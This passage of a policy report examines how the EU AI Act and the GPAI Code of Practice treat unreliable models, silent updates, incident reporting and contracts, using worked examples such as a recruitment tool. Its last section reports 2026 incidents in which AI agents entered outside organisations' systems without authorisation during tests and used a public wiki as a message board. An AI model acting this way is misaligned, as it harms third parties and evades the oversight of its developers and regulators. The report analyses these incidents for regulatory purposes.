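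On one reading, the danger from unreliable behaviour is specific to advanced models, even though weaker models also make mistakes, because capability determines which jobs people give a model. A power company would not let a weak model write instructions for its engineers, but it might trust one that is right 999 times out of 1,000. The trusted model's rare mistakes could then do more damage than the weak model's frequent ones. This reading fits Recital 110 better than the view that unreliable behaviour can never contribute to a systemic risk, because the recital lists reliability as an influence on systemic risk.

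### From identification to monitoring

Signatories complete a full risk assessment before they release a model and repeat it when circumstances change materially. In a hypothetical case, forty electricity network companies use software built on the same unreliable model to turn engineers' notes into switching orders, the instructions for connecting and disconnecting power lines.

The provider first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code requires it to consider examples that include risks to critical infrastructure, so widespread power cuts belong on the list. The provider then examines each risk's nature and possible sources, including unreliability, and decides which risks are systemic.

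The process starts from a harm and works back to its causes. A provider that does not know about the switching software may not think of garbled orders, even if it knows that its model sometimes drops words. The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Ordinary malfunction is not one of them, so the provider has to identify the danger to the power network on its own.

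For each systemic risk, the provider writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur. In one scenario, an update makes the model occasionally omit the word "not" from a switching order. The provider then gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

Suppose the companies issue 10,000 switching orders a day between them. The model garbles one in 100,000, and engineers catch 99% of the garbled ones:

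10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 0.001 undetected errors a day

That is one undetected error every 1,000 days. If the update raises the model's error rate to one in 1,000, there will be one every ten days. The model's accuracy on this task would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, from 99.999% to 99.9%, which an ordinary benchmark would probably not detect.

The provider next compares its estimate with acceptance criteria it has already set. These are usually tiers based on capability, such as how much help a model could give someone trying to build a weapon. Such tiers suit unreliability poorly because they measure what a model can do, while the danger comes from its failure at a task. For risks other than the four mandatory ones, the Code allows different criteria where tiers are unsuitable, so the provider could set a maximum rate of garbled orders. The provider must also leave a safety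 margin for uncertainty. CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although setting the level in advance makes it harder to loosen just before a launch.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before proceeding. It can hold back or withdraw the model, restrict its use, retrain it or filter its outputs, and must then repeat the assessment. In the invented case, restoring the previous version might be enough. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users try to trick the model into ignoring them, but has no similar wording for ordinary errors.

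After release, the provider continues to monitor the model by collecting evidence about how it behaves, for instance through user feedback and reports of breakdowns, and by giving independent evaluators free access to it. If, for example, a network company reports garbled orders that cast serious doubt on the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable, the provider must reassess the model.

### A much larger decline that may not count

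The same update might also lower the share of acceptable Polish-to-Portuguese translations from 95% to 90%. This decline is about 50 times as large as the one in switching orders, and thousands of businesses might notice it in their menus, product descriptions and emails. Some would lose customers, and others would pay translators to correct the mistakes.

The provider would probably not classify this as a systemic risk because, although the harm is widespread, most of it is small and businesses can undo it. The Safety and Security Chapter would then not require the provider to repair the model or tell its customers. That is reasonable for rules about large-scale danger, but the businesses would have to rely on their contracts and their own tests.

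The gap that Nolte and colleagues identified is therefore partial. An unreliable model can trigger the Code's strongest measures, including withdrawal from the market, if its failures could cause large-scale harm. Below that level, the Act contains no general duty to keep a model's performance stable. Whether failures could reach that level depends on how the model is used as well as on the task. For example, if hospitals across Europe used the model to translate instructions for medicines, the provider would have to consider the risk to public health.

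### Tests designed to find dangerous abilities

Even where unreliability could be dangerous, the Code's testing methods may not reveal it. Evaluators must try to bring out a model's full capabilities, and they must have the resources to fix software bugs and refusals that would make it look less capable. This suits tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, since one success may be enough, but measuring reliability requires counting the bad runs too. A test that recorded only the best results would have missed most of the unreliability that Laban and colleagues found in their multi-turn experiments.

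The Code allows providers to measure a model's unreliability. Evaluations can cover behavioural tendencies, and the glossary suggests running each evaluation several times under different conditions. However, the Code's detailed instructions are mostly about maximum capability.

The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer model" also emphasizes capability. It lets a provider avoid some duties, such as involving outside evaluators, if a new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores at most slightly higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A model that had become worse at everything would meet that condition. The provider would lose the exemption if it knew of a change in the model's tendencies that was likely to increase the risk materially, but a provider that had tested only for capability might not know of such a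 change.

Customers may not learn the results either. Signatories send a full report on each model to the AI Office but publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this as not transparent enough. A vendor could therefore build a product on a model without knowing that the provider had identified unreliability as a source of danger.

### Faulty updates under the Code

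If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the Code requires it to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code gives a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies as one example.

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update before the Code existed, but the update helps show how this rule might apply. There would have been a good case for a new assessment before launch, because OpenAI changed the model deliberately, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and the Code's examples of risks include those to public mental health. But OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it might have concluded that nothing important had changed. The Code also requires open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, and this requirement might have given more weight to employees'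 doubts about the new version.

The rule would have done little about the three bugs in Anthropic's servers in August 2025. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to change how the models behaved, and the company reported degraded answers and broken code, not harm on a systemic scale. Nothing in the Safety and Security Chapter clearly required Anthropic to find the bugs sooner or to warn its customers. Developers had no ordinary robustness duty to invoke, though one would have helped those who spent weeks working with a degraded model.

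### Serious incidents

The duty to report serious incidents covers accidents most directly, but only after someone has been harmed. Seriousness depends on an incident's consequences. According to the Code's text from the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report an incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities if their model directly or indirectly led to one of the harms it lists.

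| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day deadline runs from the day the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If a garbled switching order destroys a major substation on 3 March, and the network company tells the model provider on 10 March that the model may be responsible, the first report is due by 12 March. If the order only cuts power for two hours, the disruption may not be "irreversible" and the deadline may not apply, although a death during the power cut would still count as a serious incident.

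The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider can supply the root cause later, which is sensible given that Anthropic needed weeks to trace its bugs. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

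A provider may have to report harm to a single person. If the model translates "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" and a patient dies, the provider must report the death within ten days, even if it had reasonably decided that the general decline in translation quality posed no systemic risk. A hiring tool that overlooks half of the suitable applicants who submit photos of their CVs would probably not lead to a report, unless the pattern also breached discrimination law.

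When an engineer catches a dangerous order in time, the event counts as a near miss under the Code. The provider must consider near misses in its risk assessment but does not have to report each one. The provider may never hear of them, because a network company could easily blame its own software. Signatories must therefore tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents, and must also look for evidence in places such as news reports and social media.

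### Who has signed and what others must show

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The list did not include Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

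Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", as xAI must for transparency and copyright. xAI therefore has the same duty as OpenAI to give its customers an understanding of its models' limitations, but it has not accepted the Code's 14-day deadline for providing information. A company that has not signed could also assess systemic risk by a method that ignores unreliability. The Commission would then have to decide whether that method is adequate, and Recital 110 would be a good reason to reject it.

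Signing the Code of Practice does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, although CSET wrote in 2025 that signatories would benefit from one. Under Article 53 of the Act, only harmonised standards create that presumption. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance because the Commission has judged it adequate for that purpose, but signing would not excuse a provider that knew its model was garbling switching orders and left the problem out of its assessment.

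## A worked example of a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model

The following case is invented. A vendor with twelve employees sells a tool that sorts job applications into "suitable" and "unsuitable". The tool sends each CV to a large language model run by another company, and the vendor declares an accuracy of 92% in its instructions for use. A retail chain uses the tool for the 10,000 applications it receives each month. On 1 March the model provider replaces the model with a newer version under the same name, without warning its customers, and the tool's accuracy falls to 86%. In this example, the Act's high-risk duties already apply, although they will not actually bind recruitment tools until December 2027.

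### Six hundred extra mistakes

At 92% accuracy the tool makes 800 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and at 86% it makes 1,400:

10,000 × (0.92 − 0.86) = 600 extra mistakes a month

Accuracy has fallen by only 6 points, but the number of mistakes has risen by 75%. Each day this goes unnoticed adds about 20 more mistakes.

The update may have harmed more than 600 people, because 600 is the net increase in mistakes. If the new version corrects 200 of the old version's mistakes, it must also make 800 new ones.

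How easy the mistakes are to spot depends on who suffers them. Suppose one applicant in five is suitable, and the old version wrongly rejected 400 people and wrongly shortlisted another 400.

| Where the 600 extra mistakes fall | Suitable applicants rejected | Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | Length of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| All on suitable applicants | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
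| All on unsuitable applicants | 400 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Half on each | 700 | 700 | 2,000 |

If the shortlist suddenly shrank by 30%, someone would probably call the vendor. But if the mistakes split evenly between wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, the shortlist stays exactly as long as before, and an alarm that tracks only its length won't go off, even though the tool rejects another 300 suitable people a month.

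### The vendor's duties

The vendor's first duty under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* is to ensure that the tool complies with the high-risk requirements, which include Article 15. The vendor now has two problems under Article 15, because the tool's declared accuracy is wrong and its performance has been inconsistent. This is true even though another company caused the decline.

The easiest remedy would be to change "92%" to "86%" in the instructions. That would make the declaration true, but the vendor would still have to show that 86% is an appropriate level. That would be hard if the old version or a competitor's model could still reach 92%.

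Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20*, a page on the Commission's information site for the Act, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system, as appropriate, once it has reason to consider that the system does not comply. It must also inform the employers that use the system. A provider cannot avoid these duties by never checking, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission must publish a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment tools.

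Monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but testing only once a month would be hard to defend, even for a vendor with twelve employees. If the model costs 2 cents per CV, a test on 1,000 CVs costs €20. Daily testing would therefore cost about €20 for every 20 extra mistakes it could prevent.

The vendor could argue that the model provider became the hiring tool's provider under Article 25 when it updated the model on 1 March, but the argument is weak. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a third party that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. Here, the model provider changed its own model and may not even know that the hiring tool exists. If the argument succeeded, one update could make a model company responsible for thousands of products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the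 think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

### The employer's duties

The retail chain is the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the chain to use the tool according to the instructions, assign competent people with enough authority to oversee it, and monitor how it works. The chain must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

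The chain has to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of its monitoring depends partly on what the vendor wrote. If the instructions tell recruiters to check only the shortlist, they may notice that more of the people on it are unsuitable, but they will not see anyone the tool wrongly rejected.

Better instructions would require recruiters to read 200 randomly chosen rejections a month, which takes about ten hours at three minutes each. Before the update, they would find around 10 suitable applicants in the sample. After it, they would find around 17 if the extra mistakes split evenly, or 23 if the mistakes all affected suitable applicants. A result of 17 could still be due to chance, but it would justify asking the vendor to run a larger test.

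The chain must suspend the tool if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A six-point fall in accuracy may not meet that condition by itself. If recruiters find that the tool is mainly rejecting people who apply in their second language, the tool may be discriminating and the chain should stop using it.

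Applicants have a right to know that the chain uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. Article 26 does not require the chain to tell them that the system got worse in March, or to reconsider the people it rejected. The chain could do both voluntarily. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and could use them to find the March applications. Liability law determines whether those applicants could claim compensation.

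### The model provider's duties

A company that offers a model over the internet has placed it on the market, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The model provider in this case therefore has duties under Article 53, but the only ones relevant to the hiring tool concern documentation. If the provider has described the new version properly, it has probably not breached the Act, even though the update alone caused the decline.

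The documentation may not help the vendor much. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that the file a model provider keeps for regulators contains everything it must tell its customers, and more. Only that file includes the details of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. The AI Office could therefore obtain an account of what changed on 1 March, but the vendor, which has to prove that its tool complies, could not.

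### Preparing for the next update

Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper with staff of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and designed a checklist for this kind of tool. The checklist breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 requirements and 488 questions. If each question took half an hour, one employee would need about six weeks to answer them all. The researchers have not yet tested the checklist with users, so it is unclear how much it improves a product.

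Several of the questions apply to this example. One is whether the vendor has analysed the risk of "model updates outside the provider's control". Another is which failures of third-party systems could disrupt the tool, and whether the vendor has tested for them. A third is which technical measures and contractual safeguards keep accuracy at an appropriate level. On 1 March the vendor had no good answer to any of these. The paper suggests that a better-prepared vendor could point to version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring.

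Version control can include pinning, which means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of whatever the provider currently offers under a general name. If the provider allows this, the vendor can keep using the old version while it examines the new one. Pinning would not have helped against faults like those in Anthropic's servers in August 2025, which occurred without any change to the model itself. It also stops working when the provider retires the old version.

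A regression test repeats a fixed set of cases to check that nothing has become worse. The vendor could run its 1,000 test CVs on each new version before switching to it, and again every day in case something changes without notice. With 1,000 CVs, it would have about a 99% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 86%, and with 430 it would have an 80% chance. Finding the right answers takes the most work. If two recruiters spend three minutes each on every CV, the test set takes 100 hours to prepare, and the vendor has to refresh it as jobs and applications change.

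Punzi and colleagues say that users of open models can provide reports of regression tests as evidence. Customers of closed models can run such tests too, since the tests require only the model's inputs and outputs.

A fallback model from another company lets the vendor switch models when a test fails. Suppose the fallback is 90% accurate. Switching to it would cut mistakes from 1,400 a month to 1,000, but the tool would still fall short of the declared 92%. The vendor would do better to declare separate figures for both models from the start. It must also link the switch to the regression test. A switch that reacts only to outages would not activate in this case, because the new version answers every request promptly even though 14% of its answers are wrong.

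The tool's design also matters. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software as a series of steps that extract information from a CV, convert it into a form a computer can compare, score it and produce a shortlist for a recruiter. Some newer tools use a language model to extract and score in one step. If the vendor keeps the steps separate, it can test each one and may find, for example, that the new version misreads employment dates but scores them as well as before when they are correct. The vendor could then use a different model for extraction only.

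### What the vendor cannot do from outside

The vendor can measure the decline on its own. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, agrees that a provider can in principle test its finished system's performance independently. Without access to the model, though, finding out why performance fell is much harder.

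The vendor cannot inspect the training data, compare the two versions' parameters, repair the model, or restore a version that the model provider has withdrawn. It may not be able to tell a new model from a server fault. Schnurr notes that companies using a model over the internet typically have no access to the model provider's logs, although the Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks. The vendor can record only what it sent and what came back.

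Explaining a rejection is also difficult. With a closed model, the vendor can remove one item at a time from a CV and see how the score changes. This might show that a two-year career break lowered an applicant's score, but not why the new version penalizes such breaks more than the old one did. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because Punzi and colleagues caution that such explanations may be unreliable. The employer needs a better explanation because rejected applicants can have a right under Article 86 to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision.

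An open model would remove some of these obstacles. Punzi and colleagues attribute the preference for closed models to commercial pressure and better performance, but the comparisons they cite date from 2024, so a vendor choosing today should run its own test. An open model that scores 91%, and that the vendor can host itself and that changes only when the vendor updates it, may be a better basis for the product than a closed model that scores 92% now but may later change.

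### A written agreement under Article 25

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the vendor and the model provider could fill some of these gaps. The wording in force since July 2026 expressly includes AI models among the things a supplier might provide. The article does not specify, for instance, how much notice of an update is enough or which test results the supplier must hand over.

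Schnurr suggests that, for the purposes of Article 15, a supplier could share information including average performance, how performance varies between inputs and over time, events that could make it worse, the methods and scope of testing, and updates when they become available. For the hiring tool, the most useful item would be a warning before 1 March that the new version handles long documents differently, if the model provider knew this.

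Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer requests. Updates belong in the first group because a vendor cannot ask about a change it does not know about. Information about how a model handles Portuguese CVs belongs in the second because the supplier cannot guess what every customer needs. A supplier could refuse a request unconnected to a specific duty under the Act. It could also have a trusted third party check sensitive material and report to the vendor.

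Two of Schnurr's other recommendations would weaken the vendor's position. The first would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. If the vendor uses the model through a cloud company, its agreement would be with that company, which would have to get the information from the model provider. This is practical, but each extra company in the chain is another that could fail to pass on a warning.

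The second recommendation would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. Article 25(2) has such an exclusion for companies whose ordinary AI systems others turn into high-risk ones, but Article 25(4) does not. Schnurr worries that without it, duties meant for high-risk products would spread to ordinary digital services whose owners do not know where the services are used. But model providers could then add a standard sentence to their terms and leave small vendors with nothing. The research series received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which supplies AI models to other businesses, although Schnurr states that the views are the author's own.

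The problem grows if the tool becomes an agent that, for example, searches the web to check an applicant's former employers. The search company may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system, and Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible for services that a system calls only while it is running. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

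Under Article 25, a company that turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one is normally entitled, where relevant, to technical documentation and targeted access for testing. A vendor that openly builds a recruitment tool on a model has to negotiate for that documentation and access.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help small vendors most. It had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. Vendors can meanwhile borrow from other templates, such as the clauses a group drafted for public buyers of AI in 2023 with the Commission's support.

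### What the contract pays for

An agreement under Article 25(4) covers information and assistance. It does not require the model provider to keep the tool at 92%, even if the provider tells the vendor everything about the new version. Any promise about quality has to come from the commercial contract. The two contracts below are invented.

| Clause | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service supplied "as is" | Score on an agreed test stays within 2 points of its starting value |
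| Uptime | 99.9% a month | 99.9% a month |
| Model changes | At any time, without notice | 30 days' notice; old version stays available |
| Retirement of a version | 30 days' notice | 12 months' notice |
| Liability cap | Fees for the past 12 months | Ten times those fees |

The uptime clause, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, doesn't help the vendor under either contract because the service was never down. Under Contract A, the vendor has no other promise to rely on. Under Contract B, the fall from 92% to 86% on the agreed test breaches the warranty, and the missing notice is a second breach.

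The liability cap limits how much the vendor can recover for a breach. At 2 cents per CV, the vendor pays the model provider €200 a month for this customer, or €2,400 a year. Having people recheck all 10,000 applications, at three minutes each and €30 an hour, would cost the vendor €15,000. Even if Contract A contained a warranty, a cap of €2,400 would cover 16% of that, while the €24,000 cap in Contract B would cover all of it.

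A model provider would have reasonable objections to Contract B. The vendor's own standing instructions affect the score, so the parties would have to agree on fixed instructions as well as a fixed test. Keeping old versions running for a year costs money, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot promise each of them a separate test. The provider would probably charge more or offer such terms only to large buyers. A small vendor might therefore get more from a long retirement period, which the provider can offer to everyone, than from a warranty it would have to negotiate alone.

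### Complaints to the AI Office

Since the summer of 2026 the vendor has also been able to complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints that a model provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The vendor fills in a form in any official EU language, explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and its reasons for complaining, with supporting documents if possible. Under Article 89, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it must also name a point of contact at the model provider and the provisions it believes the provider has breached.

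If the vendor complained only that the update made its product worse, the complaint would probably fail, because none of those articles prohibits that. The vendor would have a better case if it could show that the provider knew the new version often misread dates and left this out of the information for customers. Its complaint would then concern inadequate documentation under Article 53, and its regression tests would be useful evidence. The vendor cannot complain anonymously. The Commission promises confidential treatment, but a firm whose only product depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain.

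The channel does not cover a refusal to sign the written agreement, because that duty is in Article 25. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules, and many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact.

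### Fine-tuning the model

The vendor might try to recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on the vendor's own examples. Schnurr notes that this may make the vendor the provider of the modified model, with its own documentation duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 discuss when companies along the supply chain count as model providers, according to LexBlog. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will probably guide enforcement, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary by SCAI, an AI centre at Sorbonne University.

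For a small vendor the amount of training is likely to be tiny. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 20,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. By the rule of thumb for training operations given earlier:

6 × 100 billion parameters × 20 million tokens = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, it took about 750,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. Under any test based on computing power, the vendor has adapted an existing model rather than made a new one. The vendor is the provider of the hiring tool either way, so fine-tuning would not relieve it of its duties under Article 15. It would also have to repeat its tests after fine-tuning, which could improve results on ordinary CVs but worsen them on unusual ones.

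### The same software in another use

The vendor now sells the same software to the retail chain's purchasing department, which receives 10,000 product pitches a month from small food producers. The software ranks the pitches, and buyers read the highest-ranked ones. The model and the fall from 92% to 86% are the same. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but not choosing which products to stock.

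| Protection | Job applications | Product pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy and resilience to errors (Article 15) | Yes | No |
| Correction or withdrawal if the system does not comply (Article 20) | Yes | No |
| Written agreement with the model provider (Article 25) | Yes | No |
| Human oversight, suspension and notice to the people affected (Article 26) | Yes | No |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Yes | No |
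| Information from the model provider (Article 53) | Yes | Yes |
| Complaint to the AI Office about the model provider (Article 89) | Yes | Yes |

The model provider's duties stay the same because they do not depend on how the model is used, but almost all of the vendor's duties disappear. Schnurr points out that EU market surveillance law still covers every AI system within the scope of the Act, and that a provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Misjudging a jam does not endanger any of these, so the vendor would not have to report it.

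The vendor therefore has no duty under the Act to retest the software after the update, and the chain has no duty to monitor it. If the vendor promised 92% in its sales contract, the chain can enforce that promise. The producers have no such contract, even though a place on the chain's shelves may be worth more to one of them than a job would be to an applicant. A producer whose pitch the new version misreads would receive no reply, and nobody would have to tell her that software had read it.

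## The agent incidents of 2026 and the first EU enforcement steps

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of model providers on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents built on their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of these organisations was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had entered the systems of three others (Fortune, 2026).

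To the organisations affected, these incidents were cyberattacks, but for a regulator they were also unintended failures, because neither developer had intended them. Article 15 does not apply to models, so the Commission has to rely on the rules about systemic risk. Even if Article 15 did apply, it might not fit these incidents well, because it covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and an agent that completes a task by forbidden means may not be malfunctioning in that sense.

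### The Commission's powers

Four articles of the Act set out the Commission's main powers over model providers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German technology site, summarises them. The uses in the last column are illustrations.

| Article | Power | Possible use after an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain the test records and the risk assessment |
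| 92 | Evaluate a model | Test how the model behaves under supervision |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, market restriction, withdrawal or recall | Keep a model off the EU market until its provider improves the safeguards |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a failure to manage the risk |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an escalating sequence of enforcement steps that begins with information requests. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

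The European Commission can evaluate a model in much more depth than a customer could. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include the model's parameters, its source code and the servers that run it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

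The Commission could have used such access to examine the servers that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, which Anthropic's customers could not do. But the Act allows evaluations only for certain purposes, such as checking whether a provider has met its duties, and no duty clearly required Anthropic to keep its servers free of ordinary bugs.

Before the Commission orders corrective measures, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

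A provider can recall a model fairly easily if the model runs on its own servers, by switching it off for European customers. It cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A recall would also disable every product built on the model, including those that had worked well. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate project risk, and to rehearse switching to another provider or to a model they host themselves.

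The upper limit for fines depends on the provider's worldwide annual turnover:

maximum fine = 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a provider simply for refusing an information request. It can do the same if the provider gives a misleading answer. A provider could therefore be fined for misleading the Commission about a model's reliability even if selling the unreliable model broke no rule.

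### From the first requests to the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reported that requests went to more than 30 providers, most of them not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests.

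On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time" for the providers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He did not announce any such measure against either company.

According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, gave more detail about the requests in her opening remarks. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, external evaluation,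 and how providers monitor the use of their models. They did not cover how often a model gives wrong or inconsistent answers.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

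Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings against a company, the company will have at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Commission can close a case without finding a breach, and reopen it if the decision to close relied on misleading information.

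More than four months had passed since the first disclosures. That delay is understandable in a complicated case with large fines at stake, but it would be very long for an everyday fault. In four months, the hypothetical hiring tool whose accuracy fell from 92% to 86% would make 2,400 extra mistakes.

### Which duties could apply

The most promising basis for a case is the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and mentions recent concern about "AI acting outside human control". Experts linked the OpenAI incident to loss of control soon after its disclosure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed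 the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model, so neither could easily argue that it had no reason to consider that risk.

An incident alone would not prove a breach, because Article 55 requires providers to manage risks, not to prevent every failure. The Commission would have to show, for instance, that a company had ignored a plausible danger, badly underestimated it or continued after clear warning signs. Suppose a developer estimates that an agent will enter an outside system once in 100,000 test runs (the numbers are invented):

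1,000 runs × 1/100,000 = 0.01 expected intrusions

1,000,000 runs × 1/100,000 = 10 expected intrusions

If the developer planned 1,000 runs and an intrusion occurred, it might have been unlucky or its estimate might have been much too low, so the Commission would want to see how it made the estimate. If the developer planned a million runs without adding safeguards, its own estimate would be evidence against it, because it should have expected about ten intrusions.

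A robustness duty like Article 15 would put more weight on the result than Article 55 does. The Commission could ask whether the model was as resilient as possible, even if the provider had followed a careful process. Under Article 55, a provider with a good risk assessment has a better defence, though it would still have to act on what the incident revealed.

The duty to report serious incidents may be easier to enforce because it has deadlines. Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Both companies informed EU officials of their cases, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Whether they met the deadline depends on when they learned of the breaches and whether the reporting duty applied to them.

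Another episode involving OpenAI raised the same question. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it. If the reporting duty applied, a late report could be a breach even if OpenAI had managed the risk well. But unwanted messages on a wiki may not be serious enough to trigger the duty.

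The cybersecurity duty is a weaker basis, although the incidents involved hacking. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises it as requiring adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer could fully protect its model against theft and still run an agent that enters somebody else's network. The two problems overlap in the test environment, which has to block intruders and contain the model. The Commission asked about environments that models cannot break out of, which suggests that it regards containment as part of security.

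### Whether the Act covers models under test

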